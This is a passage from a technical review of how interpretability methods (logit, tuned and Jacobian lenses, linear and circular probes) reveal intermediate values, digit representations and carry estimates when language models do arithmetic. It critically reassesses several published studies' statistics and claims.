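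The operator-precedence study lacks a control like the near-zero baseline, which shows that the intermediate value doesn't appear in the readings merely because the lens favours small numbers. But as in the larger comparison, the success criterion doesn't check whether the intermediate value came first, so only the example supports the sequence from nine to seven.

The logit lens also shows "nine" and then "seven" on this prompt, so the result doesn't depend on the Jacobian lens. The logit lens misses only the earlier "arithmetic" and "math". The tuned lens ranks "nine" lower in some layers, below its predictions of the next token. The logit lens takes the least compute of the three, and here it shows the values nearly as well as the Jacobian lens, which is the newest.

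A third task shows that lens readings can omit information the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages with lines of similar length. When the model continued a passage, it broke the line at about the right place, so it must have kept some track of the number of characters. Yet in their example, the Jacobian lens's readings contained no number tokens anywhere in the prompt. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and the model answered 46. Over 11 passages, the readings contained counts when the question needed one and almost none when the model only had to continue the text.

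Arithmetic might have the same two modes, with a familiar addition leaving fewer traces in the lens than an unusual one, but the line-length task doesn't test that.

Changing the lens directions for numbers is an unreliable way to change the model's computation. In one set of tests, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country, month, animal or number word with another of its kind inside the model, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Across all categories, it did in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps of number words were among the less successful, and number words had the weakest presence in the lens before the swap. The paper leaves open two explanations. The model may calculate with small integers outside the part of its state that the lens covers, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens.

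### Digits and number words

The readings for 3² − 2 were "nine" and "seven", not "9" and "7", so a search for digits alone would have missed both. The output head scores "9", "nine" and any version with a leading space or a capital letter as separate, unrelated tokens, although they stand for the same value.

Splitting a value over several tokens can even change which number seems to lead. Suppose a reading contains these probabilities:

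| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "seven" | 0.25 |
| "nine" | 0.20 |
| "9" | 0.20 |
| "7" | 0.05 |

The top token stands for seven, but adding the probabilities of all the tokens for each number gives 0.40 for nine and 0.30 for seven, so nine is more probable overall. A study that reports only the top token would place the change from nine to seven too early.

The middle layers may represent an answer in a different form from the one the model writes. In a non-arithmetic example from Gurnee and colleagues, Claude has to name the opposite of the Chinese word for "small". Lens readings from the middle layers show the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the written answer to the Chinese word for "long", so the English directions affected the output. Similarly, a model could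 represent an answer as "eleven" in its middle layers before writing "11".

In models that give each digit its own token, such as Mistral and Gemma, a number word may be the only readable form of a multi-digit intermediate value. If "eleven" is a single token in the vocabulary, it can represent 11, which takes two tokens in digits.

The operator-precedence study accepts several written forms for this reason, and the Jacobian lens results on line length likewise group two-digit numerals with number words. For a line of 40 characters, the readings included "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". These nearby values suggest that the readings reflect an estimate of the length. Number words are also ambiguous, because "forty" could be the exact number or the start of "forty-six".

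Accepting more forms also produces more false hits. "One" is often a pronoun, and "second" can be a unit of time. The remedy is to accept the same forms for every candidate. If "nine", "ninth" and "9" all count as evidence for the correct product, then "five", "fifth" and "5" have to count for the wrong one.

### Answers that change between layers

Besides reading the intermediate steps towards an answer, researchers can use the lens to compare two complete answers to the same question. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) gave models a string of wrong sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". A model that picks up the pattern should write 7, one more than the correct sum.

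Their main model was Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers. Given 16 wrong sums as examples, the model followed the pattern in 86% of cases. On 100 such prompts, they used the logit lens to track the scores of both candidate answers, here 6 and 7, at every layer. They repeated this with prompts whose examples were correct sums.

The scores from the two kinds of prompt clearly diverge after layer 25. After layer 38, the scores swing sharply from 6 towards 7 on the prompts with wrong sums, but not on the ordinary prompts. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model does the standard addition in its early layers and the extra addition in its late layers.

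The comparison controls well for one of the lens's main faults, its bias for or against particular digits at a given layer. Both kinds of prompt end in the same sum, so any such bias affects both, and a difference between them has to come from the examples. The finding that the extra one arrives late is therefore fairly secure. The conclusion about the earlier layers needs more support, because the two curves could also coincide before layer 25 if neither yet reflected anything about the sum.

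An intervention by Ye and colleagues partly supports this. They identified six attention heads that carry the extra one and replaced their outputs with those from the ordinary prompt. Accuracy on the shifted task fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads changed little. The ordinary sum therefore doesn't depend on these six heads. This doesn't prove that the model finishes the ordinary sum first, but the heads' locations match the lens curves, since they range from layer 25 to layer 39, and two of the strongest are in layer 39, where the swing occurs.

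Base-8 addition also suggests that the model produces the base-10 sum by default and that a later correction does not always change it. For example, 13 + 35 is 50 in base 8 but 48 in base 10. Ye and colleagues gave the model 32 examples in base 8 and tested 100 sums like this one, where both digits of the base-10 answer need adjusting. The model left both digits as in base 10 in 68 cases, changed only the first in 16 and adjusted both in 16. When they ablated the six heads, it gave the base-10 answer in all 100.

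*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes the bolder claim that models asked to count letters often compute the right count, but their last layers then suppress it. The study tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on prompts of the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", with a correct answer of 1, 2 or 3. The models' accuracy was close to the 33% of random guessing, and Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1".

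Part of the evidence comes from linear probes, which recovered the count from the state at the end of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, including for words outside the training set. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, the accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Much of the information about the count reaches that point, but some is lost.

The lens part uses about 100 wrongly answered prompts and measures the gap

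$$\Delta_p = P(\text{written answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

from one block to the next. The gap widened mostly at the end. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP of the second-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer 9 and its MLP 8. In LLaMA 3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points and the other blocks hardly anything.

These measurements show where the models settle on a wrong answer, but they don't establish that a correct one came before it. The selected prompts are ones the models answered wrongly, so the wrong answer must be more probable than the correct one in the final output. If both probabilities start near zero in the early layers, the gap between them has to grow somewhere. It can grow because the wrong answer "1" gains probability while the correct answer "2" stays the same, which would be promotion of "1" rather than suppression of "2".

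A more direct test would count how often the correct number ranks first among "1", "2" and "3" in a middle layer and then loses that place. The study could also have compared the written answer with the other wrong answer. If the gap between those two widened as much as the gap between the written and correct answers, the last layers would just be favouring the model's habitual reply. The study's patching experiments give some independent support, because one attention head in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely even when the head's output came from a run with the right prompt.

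## What trained probes find before the lens does

Wen and colleagues ran probes and the logit lens on the same states of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and writes one digit per token. The probes decoded digits about six layers before the logit lens did.

### The comparison on Qwen3-4B

Wen and colleagues' main dataset has 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. As the model writes each answer, they save the states from which it predicts the next digit. They stop at its first mistake, so all the earlier digits are correct for every state they analyse. This is a fairer test of the lens than looking for a tens digit at "=", because the digit they look for is always the next token.

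For each layer, they trained linear probes to predict the correct digit and the digit the model went on to write. They then looked for the same two digits with the logit lens. They did this for sums of three and of four numbers, and describe the same three stages for both:

| Layers | Linear probes | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–23 | Near chance | Near chance |
| 24–29 | High | Low |
| 30–36 | High | Rises sharply to match the probes |

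They report in their discussion that the probes' accuracy in the middle stage is above 90%, but in the caption to their graph they give it as above 80%. Either value leaves a clear gap between the methods. They give no separate figures for three and four numbers.

The change at layer 24 is also visible without a probe. In a two-dimensional map of the earlier layers, the states form ten large clusters, one for each value of the digit the model has just written. At layer 24 these clusters collapse into a single ellipse, which later separates into curves.

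Wen and colleagues write that the gap proves the middle-layer code is "orthogonal or unaligned" with the output vocabulary. That is the most likely explanation, but the gap doesn't prove it. As in Yan's study, the lens may have had a harder task than the probes. The probes chose among the ten digits, but Wen and colleagues don't say whether the lens did the same or chose among the whole vocabulary. Their description of the lens also mentions the unembedding matrix but not the final normalisation. Running a tuned lens on the same states would be a useful check, because it is trained without labels for the correct digit.

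### A digit on a circle

The lens cannot detect a digit that is encoded along directions orthogonal to the output head's rows, as in the earlier toy model. A linear probe can, because it learns its own rows for each layer.

One code that could behave this way places the ten digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Digit $t$ sits at

$$\mathrm{circle}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\; \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

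so neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. The digit 4 is at 144 degrees, which is the point (−0.81, 0.59). A circular probe learns two directions in the hidden state and converts the resulting point back to an angle. If it gets (−0.75, 0.65), the angle is 139 degrees. Dividing by 36 gives 3.9, which rounds to 4.

Suppose every digit's row in the output head is zero in these two coordinates. The lens then gives the same scores wherever the point lies on the circle. A linear probe can use $\mathrm{circle}(k)$ as its row for digit $k$, which gives a score of 1.00 for 4, 0.81 for 3 and 5, and −1.00 for 9. A later layer could make the same comparison and add the output head's row for 4 to the state. From that layer on, the lens would find the digit too.

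Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found circular codes of this kind in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave the models one number at a time, up to 2,000, then trained a circular probe for each digit on 1,800 of the numbers and tested it on the other 200. Averaged over layers from 3 upwards, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. Llama's result is more surprising because its tokeniser doesn't split numbers into single digits.

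Llama's errors in addition also suggest that it encodes numbers digit by digit. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit. Noise in a single code for the whole total would produce mostly near misses, such as 831 or 834 for 833.

### From the circle to the output

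Numbers with a token of their own may have a richer code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They model the state of a number $a$ as a matrix applied to nine values: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\, 5,\, 10,\, 100$$

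A line combined with a circle gives a helix, and this representation combines a line with four circles. The period-10 circle gives the units digit, the period-2 circle shows whether the number is odd, and the line gives its size.

To check that GPT-J uses this code, they replaced the state at one operand with the state from another sum and measured how much the logit of the other sum's answer rose. At the best layer, the real state raised it by 8.34. A state rebuilt from the nine values alone raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix therefore keeps most of the information about the operand that the model uses.

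On a circle, addition is rotation. The digit 4 is at 144 degrees and 5 is at 180, and the angles add up to 324 degrees, the position of 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in this way, in stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the operands to the last position.
2. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs of layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits.

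If this is right, a probe could decode the sum at layer 18, while the logit lens would reveal little of it until the conversion had begun. Qwen3-4B's delay between layers 24 and 30 looks similar, but nobody has shown that it has the same cause. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two operands, and the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. The geometry may also differ between models. Wen and colleagues found the digits in Qwen's last layer arranged roughly in a line, with 0 and 9 far apart, whereas on a circle they would be neighbours.

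### The correct digit behind a wrong answer

Probes can sometimes recover the correct digit from a state that leads the model to write a wrong one. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They chose 800 sums of two three-digit numbers so that the model got about half wrong, and probed the state at "=" for the first digit of the answer.

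In the last layers, the probes recovered the model's own digit about 92% of the time and the correct digit more than 90% of the time. A probe that only copied the model's output would have found the correct digit about half the time. Even if all the real probes' mistakes on the correct digit fell on sums the model got wrong, they still found it for at least 80% of those sums.

A probe that fitted a straight line to the digit failed at every layer, but a circular probe did about as well as a small neural network, as one would expect if the digits lie on a circle.

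Sun and colleagues also trained probes to detect errors, with over 90% accuracy. Without further training, the probes were about 85% accurate on the steps of word problems. Asking the model to redo the steps the probes flagged corrected at most 11.8% of the real errors.

Wen and colleagues extended the test to later digits. From the last layer's state for the fifth digit, their probes recovered the model's output 98.81% of the time and the correct digit 94.85% of the time. They also recovered the last digit of the column's raw sum (98.60%) and the incoming carry (96.84%). The probes can recover all four values from one vector because each probe uses different directions.

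The figure for the correct digit is less impressive than it looks, because the correct digit and the model's output are usually the same. A better measure is how often a probe is right when the model is wrong. Wen and colleagues measured this with a baseline that always replaces the model's digit with a probe's prediction of the correct digit. It fixed only 31.73% of the wrong digits and left 97.65% of the right ones unchanged.

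Their own correction method is more selective. It decodes the raw sum's last digit with one probe and estimates the incoming carry with another. The method keeps the model's digit if it equals the raw sum plus a plausible carry, and otherwise replaces it with the digit the two probes imply. The table gives the percentages of correct digits and correct whole answers, with the same margin for a plausible carry throughout.

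| Model and length of numbers | No correction | Plain replacement | Two-probe check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 10 digits | 86.3 / 28.1 | 89.1 / 30.0 | 89.6 / 32.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT, 10 digits | 72.9 / 31.7 | 85.0 / 37.8 | 84.9 / 35.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, 12 digits | 93.3 / 56.3 | 95.5 / 64.4 | 94.6 / 57.1 |

The two-probe check improved every model, but plain replacement did better on Qwen3-8B and on whole answers from Gemma. Wen and colleagues argue that the check is still more informative because it relies on the model's internal consistency, while replacement relies on outside supervision. This distinction is doubtful, since they also trained both of the check's probes on true values. The carry is the weaker of the two signals. When they gave the method the true carry, 96.0% of Qwen3-4B's digits were right, compared with 90.5% with the true raw sum.

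The recovered digits may also have a simpler explanation. Of 705 errors at the fifth digit, 657 were off by one, which Wen and colleagues attribute mainly to a wrong carry. In these cases, the correct digit may be the model's own second choice, in which case the output head could decode it as well as a probe can. Wen and colleagues don't report how often the correct digit ranked second.

### Running totals in long sums

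Probes have also found numbers that the model never writes. In an early study, *States Hidden in Hidden States*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked whether models keep a running total. In "13 + 24 + 41 =", for example, the state at the second plus sign would contain 37. They probed Qwen-72B at each operator of a longer sum and gave the probe ten possible totals to choose from.

| Position | Best accuracy, first ten layers | Best accuracy, later layers |
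|---|---|---|
| Second plus sign | 92% | 100% |
| Third plus sign | 92% | 99% |
| Fourth plus sign | 92% | 74% |
| Fifth plus sign | 87% | 62% |
| Equals sign | 75% | 37% |

All of these are well above the 10% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues interpret the decline as a loss of information from one total to the next, which would explain why models fail on long sums. When the prompt told the model to ignore the formula and answer "apple", the probes' accuracy fell in the later layers but not in the first ten, so the totals in the later layers depend on the task.

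To test whether the model uses its running totals, the researchers prevented later tokens from attending to the first number, so information about it could reach them only through the first plus sign. The model still got some short sums right, though many fewer than before. But at the first plus sign the model has seen only one number, so it has no running total to pass on. The test shows that later tokens can get information about a number from a neighbouring token, but it doesn't show that the model adds along the way.

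Another of their results doesn't fit well with the model keeping a running total from left to right, which would start with the first two numbers. In a sum of four numbers, the total of the last two became readable first, then the total of the last three, then the whole sum.

Later evidence from a smaller model suggests that running totals are unnecessary for short sums. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) restricted Llama-3-8B so that only the last position could combine the numbers in A + B + C. After the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's state with its average over other prompts that had the same token in that position. This average keeps the token's value but removes information about the other numbers. The last position could attend to all the others in the next two layers, and after that only to itself and the start-of-text marker.

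The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model solved, although no earlier position could have held A + B. The two open layers, 15 and 16, are also where Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues found the operands arriving in Llama 3 8B. Mamidanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to both the full and the restricted model and found the answer among the top three tokens from about layer 24.

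This is strong evidence that the model can add without keeping a running total, but weaker evidence that it normally adds this way. The restricted model got almost no word problems right, so the shortcut isn't the only way Llama adds. The result also provides little evidence about Chen and colleagues' longer sums in a model nine times as large.

### Could the probe be doing the sum?

An objection to all these results is that a probe might add the operands itself, and so succeed even if the model had computed nothing.

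How serious this is depends on the probe. Suppose a state encodes two digits separately and a linear probe must find the last digit of their sum. The probe's score for each answer is then the sum of two amounts, one depending on the first digit and one on the second. Take 0 + 0 and 5 + 5, which end in 0, and 0 + 5 and 5 + 0, which end in 5. To get all four right, the probe's score for 0 minus its score for 5 must be positive for the first two sums and negative for the last two. But this difference has the same total over each pair, because both pairs use the same digits in the same places, so the probe must get at least one of the four wrong. All 100 combinations of digits fall into groups of four like this one, so the probe's accuracy cannot exceed 75%. A third operand doesn't raise the limit, because the same argument holds for each value it can take.

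Wen and colleagues' linear probes exceed 75% accuracy from about layer 24, so they are probably doing more than adding separately encoded digits. However, they could still be combining separate inputs if the state retains the carry out of the current column, which the model needed to write the previous digit. The next digit would then be the column's total minus ten times that carry, which a linear probe can compute. Probing layers 23 and 24 for the operand digits and the outgoing carry would show whether accuracy jumps because these inputs become available or because the result does.

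The limit doesn't apply to Sun and colleagues, because their sums stay below 1,000 and the first digit rises with the total. They tested the objection directly. At layer 5, small neural networks could decode each operand digit with 88% to 100% accuracy, but similar probes could find the correct answer only in much deeper layers, so having the operands was not enough to find the answer. However, later layers might hold the operands in a form that is easier to add, and the probes had only 560 training sums. Sun and colleagues conclude that their probes probably refine partial, noisy information about the result.

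Four controls address the objection:

| Control | What it tests | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Whether the probe can learn an invented addition table as easily as the real one | Kantamneni and Tegmark, in a related form |
| Weaker probes | Whether the result survives when the probe can compute less | Chen and colleagues; Sun and colleagues; Wen and colleagues, through linear probes |
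| Operand-only baseline | How well a probe does with the operands but no result | Sun and colleagues, in part |
| Intervention | Whether changing the decoded value changes the output | Levy and Geva; Kantamneni and Tegmark; Wen and colleagues, at the last layer |

Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order and found that this helix had no causal effect on the answer. Levy and Geva's probes for other number bases provide a similar control. A state that determines a number's decimal digits also determines its digits in base 9, but the probes for base 9 were right at most 8% of the time, so these probes evidently can't compute everything that a state determines. Base 5 was an exception, with an accuracy of 67% in Llama and 72% in Mistral.

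Chen and colleagues reduced the hidden layer of their probe to ten units. This lowered accuracy only slightly up to layer 65 of Qwen-72B but sharply in later layers, so the objection is harder to dismiss there.

Interventions are the most direct test of whether a model uses what probes find, but they don't always work fully. Levy and Geva moved one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and had Llama complete "375 + 0 =". The model gave the exact intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar change based on a linear code succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model does use the circles, but it must also draw on information that these probes miss or that had already moved elsewhere by layer 3, where Levy and Geva intervened.

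Wen and colleagues shifted last-layer states from the region for one digit towards the region for the next, and the output changed accordingly. Only the output head comes after that layer, so the test cannot show whether the model uses the digits that probes decode at layers 24 to 29. To test that, they would have to change the digit at those layers and let the rest of the network run.

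## How many later digits are known when the first is written

After "147 + 255 =", Mistral and Gemma write 4 from the hidden state at "=". In Pal and colleagues' numbering for the future lens, the tokens 4, 0 and 2 are at N=0, N=1 and N=2. The future lens tests whether the state that yields 4 also predicts 0 and 2.

No published study seems to have applied a future lens to the digits of a sum. The closest is Kim and Lee's work on forecasting a word from "a" or "an". For sums, the nearest substitute is a linear probe for each digit. The main difference is that the probe predicts the correct digit, while a linear future lens predicts the digit the model goes on to write. These digits are nearly always the same for a model that rarely makes mistakes.

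### Probes for each digit

Baeumel and colleagues trained such probes on 4,500 sums of two three-digit numbers and tested them on another 500. They trained a separate probe for each answer digit at each layer, using the state at the last token of the prompt. Mistral-7B answered 93.4% of sums of this kind correctly, and Gemma-7B 96.5%.

In both models, the probes recovered the hundreds digit with high accuracy. They did worse on the tens digit and much worse on the units digit, where accuracy stayed below 24% at every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. In Llama-3-8B, the probes recovered all three digits well, as expected, because the model writes the whole answer as one token. This agrees with Yan's finding that the carries are readable by layer 19.

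Baeumel and colleagues interpret the low score for the units digit as evidence that Mistral and Gemma do not use the units column when they write the hundreds digit. But to write 4, a model needs only the carry out of the units column. Suppose the state contained this carry and nothing else about the units. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry, and their most common result digit is 0, with 9 pairs. Among the 55 pairs without a carry, the most common is 9, with 10 pairs. A probe could then predict the units digit correctly for only 19 of the 100 pairs. A score just under 24% is therefore compatible with the state containing the carry, and a probe for the carry itself would be a better test.

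The low score is better evidence that the state doesn't hold the units digits of both operands in an easily decodable form. If it held their exact values, a linear probe could reach the 75% limit derived in the previous section. It would only have to identify the ten sums from 5 to 14, which all end in different digits and cover 75 of the 100 digit pairs.

The type of probe is probably not the cause, because Baeumel and colleagues used a classifier for the ten digits, which can also read digits arranged on a circle.

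A probe can still miss information that is present. Merin (2026) looked for a digit that a model only had to copy from a word problem in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. At the last prompt token, ordinary probes recovered the digit at most 52% of the time, even when trained on 45,000 questions. Merin then compared prompts that were identical except for that digit and trained probes on the differences between their states. These probes recovered the digit 79% to 88% of the time on average in three models, and more often in a fourth, so the states did contain it.

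This is less of a concern for the probes on Mistral and Gemma, because their prompts contained only an addition problem. On such prompts, Merin's ordinary probes recovered both operands with 96% to 100% accuracy, though in other models.

### A rule that looks one column ahead

The probe results led Baeumel and colleagues to propose that a model takes only the next column to the right into account when it writes a digit. If it adds $k$ numbers, the next column can itself receive a carry of up to $c_{\max} = \lfloor 9k/10 \rfloor$. The rule ignores where in that range the carry lies and considers only the two extremes:

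$$c_i^{h} \in \left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{r_{i-1}}{10} \right\rfloor,\; \left\lfloor \frac{r_{i-1} + c_{\max}}{10} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

Here $r_{i-1}$ is the raw sum of the next column and $c_i^h$ is the model's estimate of the carry from that column. If the two values agree, the carry is certain; otherwise, the rule picks one at random.

With two numbers, $c_{\max}$ is 1 and the values differ only when the next column adds up to 9. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, which produces a carry whether or not the units do, so the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the rule gives 3 or 4 with equal probability.

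Baeumel and colleagues built five datasets of 100 sums each to test the rule. The table shows the percentage of sums for which each model wrote the hundreds digit correctly.

| Dataset | Example | Tens column adds up to | Rule | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS1: no carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | Less than 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DS2: carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | Less than 9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
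| DS3: carry from the units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 50 | 77 | 81 |
| DS4: the tens produce a carry themselves | 252 + 163 = 415 | More than 9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| DS5: no carry, but the tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 50 | 71 | 86 |

The rule correctly identifies where the errors occur. Probes for the hundreds and tens digits also did worse on DS3 and DS5 than on the other datasets, though Llama-3 itself got every hundreds digit right on those two.

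But Mistral and Gemma do much better on the hard cases than the rule predicts. The sums in DS3 and DS5 differ systematically only in the units column, so a model that ignored the units could not distinguish them. Its accuracies on the two datasets would add up to about 100%, however often it carried. If it always carried, for example, it would score 100% on DS3 and 0% on DS5. Mistral's accuracies add up to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, far more than sampling error could explain. Both models must therefore use some information from the units column when they write the first digit, even if unreliably.

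### The predicted 97.4%

Baeumel and colleagues also calculate how often the rule should get the first digit right overall. The tens column can add up to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18, and only 9 is ambiguous:

$$\frac{18 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{19} = 0.974$$

On 5,000 random sums, Mistral got the first digit right 94.6% of the time, or 97.5% with a worked example in the prompt. Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0%. Baeumel and colleagues describe this as an almost exact match.

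However, the calculation treats all 19 values as equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, while only one pair adds up to 0 and one to 18. With random digits, the tens column adds up to 9 in 10% of sums, so the rule predicts an accuracy of 95%. Three of the four measured accuracies are two to three percentage points higher, a gap at least six times the sampling error.

The calculation matches 97.4% because two mistakes cancel out. The calculation uses about half the true number of hard sums. Under the rule, models get half of the hard sums wrong, but Mistral got only about a quarter wrong. A quarter of 10% is close to half of 5.3%, so both give an error rate of about 2.6%.

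### More numbers and longer numbers

Adding more numbers allows larger carries, which makes more column sums ambiguous. With four numbers, the carry can be as high as 3. If the tens digits add up to 28, the carry into the hundreds can be 2 or 3, depending on the units.

The correct weighting is simple here too, because the last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be any digit from 0 to 9. Therefore $c_{\max}/10$ of all column sums are ambiguous. The rule gets half of these wrong, so its accuracy is $1 - c_{\max}/20$. The table compares this accuracy with the published predictions and with the models' first-digit accuracy when given no worked example.

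| Numbers added | Rule, as published | Rule, with random digits | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

The corrected figures are approximate for four-digit answers, because the first digit then depends on the hundreds column, where the operands' digits range only from 1 to 8.

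Baeumel and colleagues see the rule as an upper limit on accuracy and report a closer fit when the prompt includes a worked example. The decline is weak evidence for the rule, because any method that has trouble with carries would do worse as ambiguous columns become more common. A short lookahead also can't explain all the errors. The units digit doesn't depend on a carry, but when adding four numbers, Mistral wrote it correctly only 64% of the time and Gemma 58%, so these models also have trouble adding up a single column.

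Llama-3 faces the lookahead problem when an answer spans two tokens, so Baeumel and colleagues also tested it on six-digit numbers. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry from the tens had to pass through a hundreds column that added up to 9, but not when the hundreds column produced the carry itself. This suggests that the model can look ahead by only one digit rather than a whole token.

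The experiments did not include the matching case, in which the hundreds column adds up to 9 and receives no carry, so the results can't show whether Llama-3 ignores the tens digits or uses them unreliably, as Mistral and Gemma do with the units digits.

### A carry estimated from all the lower columns

Wen and colleagues propose that models estimate the carry from all the columns to the right at once, giving each column a tenth of the weight of the one before. They call this quantity the carry potential:

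$$\Phi_i = \frac{r_{i-1}}{10} + \frac{r_{i-2}}{100} + \frac{r_{i-3}}{1000} + \dots, \qquad c_i = \lfloor \Phi_i \rfloor$$

Rounding the potential down always gives the true carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the potential is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so the carry is 1.

The digits after the decimal point in the potential are the remaining digits of the answer. Without the hundreds, the sum is 47 + 55 = 102, so the potential is 1.02, which gives the carry 1 and then the digits 0 and 2. A model that represented the potential exactly would therefore also represent all the later digits when it wrote the first.

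According to Wen and colleagues, models have only a noisy estimate, $\hat\Phi = \Phi + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The model rounds this estimate down and makes an error when the noise pushes it across a whole number. If $\delta$ is the fractional part of the true potential and $Q(z)$ the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the error rate is

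$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

The formula predicts many errors near whole numbers and almost none halfway between them. Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-4B's sums of three ten-digit numbers. The best fit had a noise level $\sigma$ of about 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. They found similar patterns in Qwen3-8B ($\sigma$ = 0.05) and Gemma-3-4B ($\sigma$ = 0.07). $\sigma$ rose from 0.05 with three operands to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five.

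With $\sigma = 0.05$, the formula gives a 34% chance that a model writes 3 instead of 4 as the first digit of 147 + 255. This estimate is rough, because Wen and colleagues found that the first and last digits of an answer don't fit the pattern.

Noise of this size would also limit a future lens, which could recover the tens digit from the noisy estimate about 60% of the time but the units digit no more often than chance. That resembles the probe results for Mistral and Gemma, but the lookahead rule implies much the same. If the state contained the raw sum of the tens column but not the carry from the units, the best guess would be no carry, which would give the right tens digit 55% of the time. The probe results therefore don't favour either account.

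Wen and colleagues give two more pieces of evidence that models encode the potential itself. The states in Qwen3-4B's last layer change smoothly as the potential rises, and rounding down a trained probe's estimate of the potential gives the right carry 92.1% of the time.

Neither is strong evidence that the state reflects distant columns. Each column has a tenth of the weight of the one before it, so it contributes a hundredth as much variance. The next column alone therefore accounts for 99% of the variance in the potential, and a state that tracked only that column would also seem to change smoothly with the potential.

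The high accuracy of probes for the carry has the same explanation. If three numbers are added and the three possible carries are equally common, guessing the likelier carry from the next column alone would be right about 96% of the time. The probe that Wen and colleagues trained on balanced data scored 96.8%. A more informative test would keep the raw sum of the next column fixed. For two numbers, it would use only additions in which that column adds up to 9 and check whether a probe can tell a potential of 0.90 from one of 0.98.

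### Where the two accounts disagree

The lookahead rule and the carry potential make clearly different predictions for some sums. The table gives the chance of a wrong hundreds digit under each, with $\sigma = 0.05$ for the carry potential.

| Sum | Tens column | Potential | Lookahead rule | Noisy potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 255 = 402 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 147 + 252 = 399 | 9 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |
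| 140 + 250 = 390 | 9 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 + 250 = 400 | 10 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8 | 0.98 | 0% | 34% |

In 150 + 250, the tens column adds up to 10 and produces a carry whatever the units are, so the lookahead rule always gives the right answer. The potential is exactly 1.00, so noise would push the estimate below the threshold half the time. In 140 + 250, the tens column adds up to 9, so a model using the lookahead rule would have to guess, while the potential is 0.90, safely below 1. Round numbers like these may be familiar from training, so a proper test would need sums such as 351 + 452, which has a tens column of 10 and a potential of 1.03.

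Nobody seems to have run this comparison, but the five datasets offer some evidence. Averaged over all possible units digits, the noisy potential predicts an accuracy of 68% on DS3 and 76% on DS5. Mistral scored 77% and 71%, and Gemma scored 81% and 86%. These scores are much closer to the noisy potential's predictions than to the 50% predicted by the lookahead rule. The close agreement for Mistral may be partly luck, since the noise level comes from a different model and longer sums.

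The results on DS4 slightly favour the lookahead rule. If the dataset's digits are random, about a fifth of its sums have a tens column of exactly 10, and the noisy potential predicts two or three errors per 100 sums. Mistral made none and Gemma made one. These counts are too small to settle the matter, and a dataset containing only sums with a tens column of exactly 10 would be far more informative.

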